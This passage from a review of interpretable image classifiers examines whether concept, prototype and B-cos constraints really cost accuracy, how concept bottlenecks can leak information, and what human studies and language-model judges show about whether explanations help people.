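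OPAL's accuracy gain on CUB may reflect a weak baseline. OPAL scored 85.6 per cent, against 84.2 per cent for the ConvNeXt-Tiny that Carretero and colleagues compared it with, but Janusz and colleagues got 88.4 per cent from the same backbone. The larger ConvNeXt-Base scored only 82.1 per cent in the OPAL experiments, which suggests that the training settings didn't suit the ordinary networks.

Much of OPAL's gain also has little to do with its constraints on location. Across five datasets, full OPAL beat the ordinary network by an average of 1.6 points, but beat the version without the softmax and the maximum over locations by only 0.3.

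The two ResNet-50 conversions have the same problem with baselines. The converted network was more accurate than the original with short training but 3.6 points less accurate than the original with long training. In both cases, Arya and colleagues trained the converted network for up to 90 more passes through the data, then compared it with an original that had no extra training. A fair control would give the original those passes too.

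Poor training can also make a constraint seem to reduce accuracy more than it has to. The smallest vision transformer that Böhle and colleagues trained from scratch as a B-cos network was 10.3 points less accurate than the ordinary version. When Arya and colleagues instead converted the ordinary version into a B-cos network, it lost 1.0 point. The designs differ slightly, but most of the 10.3-point loss evidently came from the difficulty of training the network.

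Rudin makes a similar point about decision trees. Breiman's procedure for fitting them used rules of thumb and could miss an accurate small tree that modern optimisers find. Trees fitted to learned features may have the same problem. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary decision tree on a ResNet-18's features scored 64.5 per cent, compared with 75.9 for the original network and 77.1 for the neural-backed tree. Wan and colleagues attribute the ordinary tree's low score to overfitting, so a better way of fitting it might recover some of the 11 points it lost relative to the network. Their own tree was also trained with an extra loss that the baseline lacked, and this loss improved even the ordinary final layer by up to two points on some datasets.

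Varying the strength of a single constraint avoids some of these problems. In B-cos networks, a larger $B$ forces the weights to align more closely with the image. Böhle and colleagues found that raising $B$ lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly, from 93.8 per cent at $B = 1.25$ to 93.2 at 2 and 92.4 at 2.5, but made the maps better at locating the right object. Erion and colleagues' smoothness penalty also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 far less when it was weaker.

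### When information gets around the constraint

Even with a strong baseline, equal accuracy is weak evidence that a constraint costs nothing, because the constraint may not be restricting much. In a label-free concept model, a linear layer $V$ turns the backbone's features $z$ into concept scores, and another linear layer $W$ turns those into class scores. But

$$W(Vz) = (WV)z$$

so the class scores are still a linear function of the backbone's features, as they are in an ordinary network. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, whereas a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 features. Unless $V$ has an unusual structure, someone could recover every feature exactly from the concept scores. This "bottleneck" is wider than the layer that feeds it.

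For example, suppose the score for "striped chest" is $s_1 = z_1 + 0.1z_2$ and the score for "streaked breast" is $s_2 = z_1$. A final layer with weights of 10 and −10 computes $10s_1 - 10s_2 = z_2$. If $z_2$ responds to open water, the model can use the water to identify a gull while its explanation lists "striped chest" and "streaked breast."

The sparse final layer restricts the model, but the concept layer can loosen that restriction. On CIFAR-100, Xie and colleagues report 70.1 per cent accuracy for an ordinary final layer on CLIP's features and 58.3 for a sparse one. Their two-level concept model, which also has a sparse final layer, reached 69.5 per cent. The 11-point gain presumably arises because each concept score mixes many features, so a few weights on scores can draw on far more features than a few weights on the features themselves. The scores can't add information about an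 image that the features lack.

Prototype networks have a similar loophole when each feature draws on the whole image. By contrast, B-cos networks aren't designed to withhold information, so it is less surprising when they match the accuracy of ordinary networks.

Accuracy can fall much further when the bottleneck passes less information. With 22 of CUB's concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's independently trained bottleneck was about 26 points less accurate than the leaky model, and the accuracy achievable from the per-image labels in Saralajew and colleagues' audit was even lower. A model that really depended on named concepts might therefore lose 25 points or more on CUB, rather than two or three. This estimate is rough because a longer list of concepts or better labels could reduce the loss considerably.

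### Measuring the true price

For a concept list, the price has an exact definition. Let $A(Z)$ be the best accuracy that any classifier could reach from information $Z$:

$$A(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_y P(y \mid Z)\big]$$

Let $A(X)$ be the best accuracy achievable from the image $X$, and $A(C)$ the best achievable from the true concept values $C$. Restricting a classifier to the concept list lowers this limit by $A(X) - A(C)$. Suppose there are 200 equally common species, and a perfect classifier could identify them all from photographs. If the list gives 160 of them unique descriptions but leaves the other 40 in indistinguishable pairs, the best accuracy from the list is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 90$ per cent, a loss of 10 points. If a model that relied only on the concepts lost 15 points, the other five would come from imperfect recognition or training. A model that lost only two points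 would have to be using something besides the concepts.

Nobody can observe $A$ directly, but an experiment could estimate the price. Researchers would

1. have several annotators label the visible attributes in each photograph, without knowing the species;
2. train a network to predict each attribute from a crop of the relevant body part, and pass only yes-or-no answers to the species classifier;
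3. give an unconstrained network with the same backbone the same photographs, outside data, training time and number of attempts to find good settings;
4. repeat both with lists of different lengths and several random starts;
5. train a species classifier on the annotators' labels, to separate the limits of the list from errors in recognising attributes.

The crops need checking too, since a picture of a wing may be enough to recognise the species. A useful control would replace the named attributes with the same number of arbitrary yes-or-no properties of the crops. If the classifier were just as accurate with these, its accuracy wouldn't depend on what the names mean.

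If the gap nearly closed as the list grew, and edited photographs confirmed that each answer followed its attribute, the result would strongly support Rudin's view for a problem with little noise. If a gap of 20 points remained even with the annotators' own labels, better training of the network couldn't close it. The researchers would need to make the list richer or let the model use evidence that nobody has named.

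## Whether the explanations help people

A loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if people make better decisions with a model they can follow, but researchers rarely test whether people do. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that only 128 of 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability (0.7 per cent) reported a study with people.

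"Help" can mean several things. People may get better at predicting the model's output, which is the usual meaning of simulatability in these studies. They may notice more of its errors or make more accurate decisions with its support. They may also learn to rely on it only when it is right.

An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. Suppose a model is right about a share $p$ of images, and a person who sees its answers is right about a share $a$ of those images and a share $b$ of the rest. The person's overall accuracy is

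$$A = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Someone who always copies a model that is right 80 per cent of the time ($p = 0.8$) predicts its output perfectly and scores 80 per cent, but never catches an error. An explanation that makes every answer more convincing can improve people's accuracy with a good model but reduce it with a weaker one. For example, it might raise a person's accuracy when the model is right ($a$) from 0.8 to 0.9, and lower their accuracy when the model is wrong ($b$) from 0.7 to 0.4. Their overall accuracy would then rise from 78 to 80 per cent with $p = 0.8$, but fall from 76 to 70 per cent with $p = 0.6$.

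Many recent studies address the easier question of whether people understand an explanation, not whether it helps them judge a prediction. In one study from *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and described the concepts they recognised in a word or two. For *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged whether concepts were interpretable. For *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people named objects in masked photographs and, after learning the right answer, chose the clearest heatmap.

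### Heatmaps and prototypes compared

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with prototypes in 19 online studies of 50 people each. Most used bird photographs and hid the species names, so that people had to rely on the explanations rather than on what they already knew. In the agreement task, people saw the explanation for one prediction and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species.

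| Result on CUB | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| True species picked out of four, when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions from every method. Grad-CAM's maps hardly helped them tell right predictions from wrong ones, but gave by far the best result when people could compare four maps. The maps seem to have helped there by showing which species the model favoured. When the model was wrong, people identified its choice 53.6 per cent of the time but the true species only 26.4 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The 71.2 per cent in the table therefore largely measures how well people could predict the model's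 choice.

The prototype results are weak even though Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations. They left out ProtoPNet's weights and similarity scores, and asked people to make only the last two decisions in a ProtoTree. Participants understood decision trees, since they answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about a simple example correctly. But their ratings of how alike two patches look had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores, and no significant relation to ProtoPNet's either. So the gap between human and model similarity that Hoffmann and colleagues produced with noise and compression also exists for ordinary photographs.

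*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people differ greatly in how they use finely graded ratings. It also objects that HIVE hid the similarity values and grouped the prototypes by class, although many of these models don't work that way. The second objection is a fair criticism of what HIVE tested, but ProtoPNet's full explanation is more complicated, and people are unlikely to find it easier to use.

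Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. Few constrained models in the matched comparisons lose that much accuracy, but a preference for explanations isn't evidence that explanations improve decisions.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) repeated both tasks in a pilot study with 33 people, using its own model, IsoPartFormer. IsoPartFormer is a vision transformer that processes each part of the bird without access to the rest. Its class score is an exact sum of contributions from parts and pairs of parts. The contributions it assigned to parts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effects of removing those parts, compared with at most 0.34 for the other part-based models tested.

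| Method | Picked the true species | Picked the model's species | Judged whether the prediction was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

IsoPartFormer did best in the first two columns and Grad-CAM in the third, so the ranking depends on the measure. The study is too small to settle much, and in the first column IsoPartFormer's lead is statistically significant only over PDiscoFormer. The second column comes from the same answers as the first. Participants tried to identify the bird, and Tomczyk and colleagues counted how often their choice matched the model's, rather than asking them to predict the model's choice.

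### Learning to predict a classifier

In HIVE, people could see the explanations while they answered, so an explanation could reveal the prediction. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, removed the explanations before testing people. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with a classifier's predictions and attribution maps, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. One comparison group studied the predictions alone, and another saw maps of whatever stood out visually, regardless of the classifier. Altogether, 1,150 people took part.

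Usefulness is people's accuracy with maps divided by their accuracy without them, averaged over the sessions. In the first task, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. People who had seen no maps predicted its output correctly 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent of the time in the three sessions. With Grad-CAM, they reached 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent, which gives a usefulness score of 1.34. Maps also helped with leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by shape. Plain saliency maps and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored highest on that task, at 1.13. None of the six methods helped people predict when a ResNet-50 would confuse kit foxes with red foxes.

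Colin and colleagues' explanation is that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. The location is enough for the husky classifier, because anyone who sees the highlighted snow can work out the rule. It isn't enough for the foxes, because highlighting a region doesn't show which of its features mattered, as with the highlighted wing. Their finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike supports this explanation, but three tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

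In the same study, maps with better deletion scores weren't more useful, and were perhaps slightly less so. Deletion scores are an unreliable measure of faithfulness, so this result doesn't mean faithfulness is unhelpful.

### How many concepts people can use

Concepts can supply the missing information about what mattered, but checking them takes effort. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave 125 people photographs and asked most of them to tick which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present. A program used the ticks to calculate scores for four classes. The last column shows how often the class with the highest score was the one the model had predicted. The others instead saw ten example images per class and guessed the model's prediction.

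| Explanation | Median seconds per image | Present concepts that people recognised | Model's output predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 | – | 60.0% |

The study included only photographs for which the program would predict the model's output correctly if people ticked exactly the right concepts. People's mistakes in recognising concepts removed most of the advantage over example images.

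Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. When they offered people explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, and showed the share of predictions each explained correctly, 82 per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6 per cent chose 64. But no task used more than 32 concepts, and people predicted the output about as well with 32 as with 8. The evidence therefore supports a preference for short lists rather than a sharp limit at 32. The usual 112 attributes for CUB are far more than most of these participants wanted.

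### Deciding with a concept bottleneck model

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether people make better decisions with named concepts, using models limited to six concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) also let people change concept values. According to Bogani and colleagues, its main experiment used the card game blackjack, had only 13 people per condition and lacked an unaided group.

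The new experiments are much larger, with 705 participants and 6,959 decisions in the final analysis. In one task, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they classified photographs from CUB as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person received one of four levels of support:

- none;
- the model's predicted label;
- the label and the six concepts, each marked as detected or not detected;
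- the same display with concepts that people could switch on or off, after which the model recalculated its prediction.

Each participant classified ten items without learning whether their answers were correct. The model was right on eight of the items, so anyone who always copied it would score 80 per cent.

The email task was familiar, but its concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were open to interpretation. Few people know the two sparrows in the bird task, but most can see a striped chest. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 74 per cent of the labels for emails and 90 per cent for birds. Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which all six bird concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, which avoids much of the problem with CUB's class-level labels.

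The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. Three of the figures for birds the model misclassified are estimates from the formula above, and rounding could shift them by four or five points.

| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds the model got right | Birds the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
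| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

For emails, people made better decisions with any of the three kinds of support than without help, and adding concepts to the label brought no significant overall benefit. But the concepts did help people resist the model's errors. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the label.

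For birds, both groups given concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but the group given only the label did not. The improvement came from birds that the model classified correctly. On birds it misclassified, people seem to have done worse with support than without it, as the formula's example suggests, though these differences weren't statistically significant.

People mostly used the switches as intended. With birds, they changed 33 per cent of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5 per cent of those it had got right. With emails, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent. When people changed at least one concept for a bird, they classified it correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent when they changed none. For emails, there was no such difference.

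About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. If we leave them out of the bird results, accuracy with editable concepts rises from 83 to 86 per cent, which is just significantly better than the 79 per cent with the label alone ($p = 0.049$). Bogani and colleagues conclude that active interaction is crucial. This seems too strong, because people who check the concepts may be more careful in general. They reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, but careful checking may help more when the concepts are easy to see. It is fairer to compare everyone in the randomly assigned groups. People who could change the concepts scored 83 per cent, and people who could only look at them scored 82.

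The bird experiment also lost 38 per cent of its recruits, mostly because they failed attention checks, and two-thirds of those who failed were in the unaided group. The people left in that group may have been unusually attentive, so the experiment could understate the benefit of support.

### Trust in the model

Seeing or editing concepts didn't significantly change people's overall trust in the model. But on one of the eight questionnaire items, whether the system could do the task better than a novice, people who edited concepts gave lower ratings than people who saw only the label. On a seven-point scale, their median was 3.5 instead of 4 for emails, and 4 instead of 5 for birds. The model's 80 per cent accuracy was above the unaided participants' average in both tasks, so more trust on this point would have been justified. With birds, people who could edit the concepts were more confident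 in their own answers than unaided people.

Wrong concepts may lead people to reject a model's correct answers. In an exploratory analysis of birds that the model classified correctly, people who couldn't edit the concepts tended to do worse as more of the displayed concepts were wrong, while people who could edit them did not. The difference between the groups was barely significant ($p = 0.042$), and no photograph had more than two wrong concepts.

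Well-calibrated trust is also uncommon in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review that includes systems that don't use images, found that clinicians' trust matched the system's competence in 11 of 57 studies.

### Language models in place of participants

Studies with people cost less than many researchers assume. Kim and colleagues paid 50 people a total of 70 dollars in one study, and they say the real obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design such studies. Some researchers nevertheless replace human participants with language models.

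*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined how well language models predict the output of a text classifier. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, language models scored over 70 per cent without explanations or examples, presumably because they tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations made little difference to their scores.

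Replacing the class names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested a useless explanation whose only concept was the name of the predicted class. It beat every real method because it revealed which class each number stood for. These experiments used text, but an explanation for a photograph could leak the label in the same way.

Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026), in *CBX-Bench*, use multimodal models to judge concept explanations. They first collected 2,700 human judgments on 300 photographs of birds, objects and scenes. Participants saw each photograph's true class and explanations from two concept bottleneck models, then chose the more useful explanation or called it a tie. Each explanation gave the model's prediction and the five largest concept contributions to it. Three people judged each of the 900 comparisons, and all three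 agreed on only 31 per cent of them.

Five small open-weight models then scored each explanation separately from 1 to 9. With $s_j$ for the score from judge $j$, the council's rating is

$$q = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5} s_j - 5}{40}$$

so scores of 7, 8, 6, 7 and 7 give a rating of 0.75. Scoring explanations one at a time avoids a problem with direct comparisons, where swapping the order of two explanations changed a judge's answer in 17 to 33 per cent of cases.

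When people clearly preferred one explanation to another, the council agreed with them 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement rose to 83.3 per cent when those clear preferences were unanimous. With ties included, it was 56.9 per cent, compared with 34.9 per cent by chance. These figures are probably a little high, because Karadag and colleagues used the same human answers to choose this council from 21 options.

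A more accurate model doesn't always get a higher rating. On 100 ImageNet classes, V2C-CBM was the most accurate of five models but had the lowest rating, 0.37. The caption model of Cagliyan and colleagues had the highest, 0.74, and also came first on CUB. Its explanations weren't part of the human study, so its lead is based only on the judges' ratings. The judges may give higher ratings to phrases that another multimodal model wrote. Three of the benchmark's developers also worked on the caption model.

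Even perfect agreement with people would only show that the council shares their preferences. The judges never see how the model computed its answer, and they are instructed to assess whether the concept weights look plausible. The benchmark also rescales the five contributions to sum to 1, which hides how much of the decision they leave out. Srivastava and colleagues found that this omitted share can be large for the label-free model, one of the three in the human study.

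To test how much this matters, researchers could have the judges rate a control list of visible features typical of the predicted class, written by a language model given only the photograph and the prediction. If the judges rated this list above the real explanations, the benchmark would be rewarding good descriptions of the photograph, regardless of what the classifier had used.
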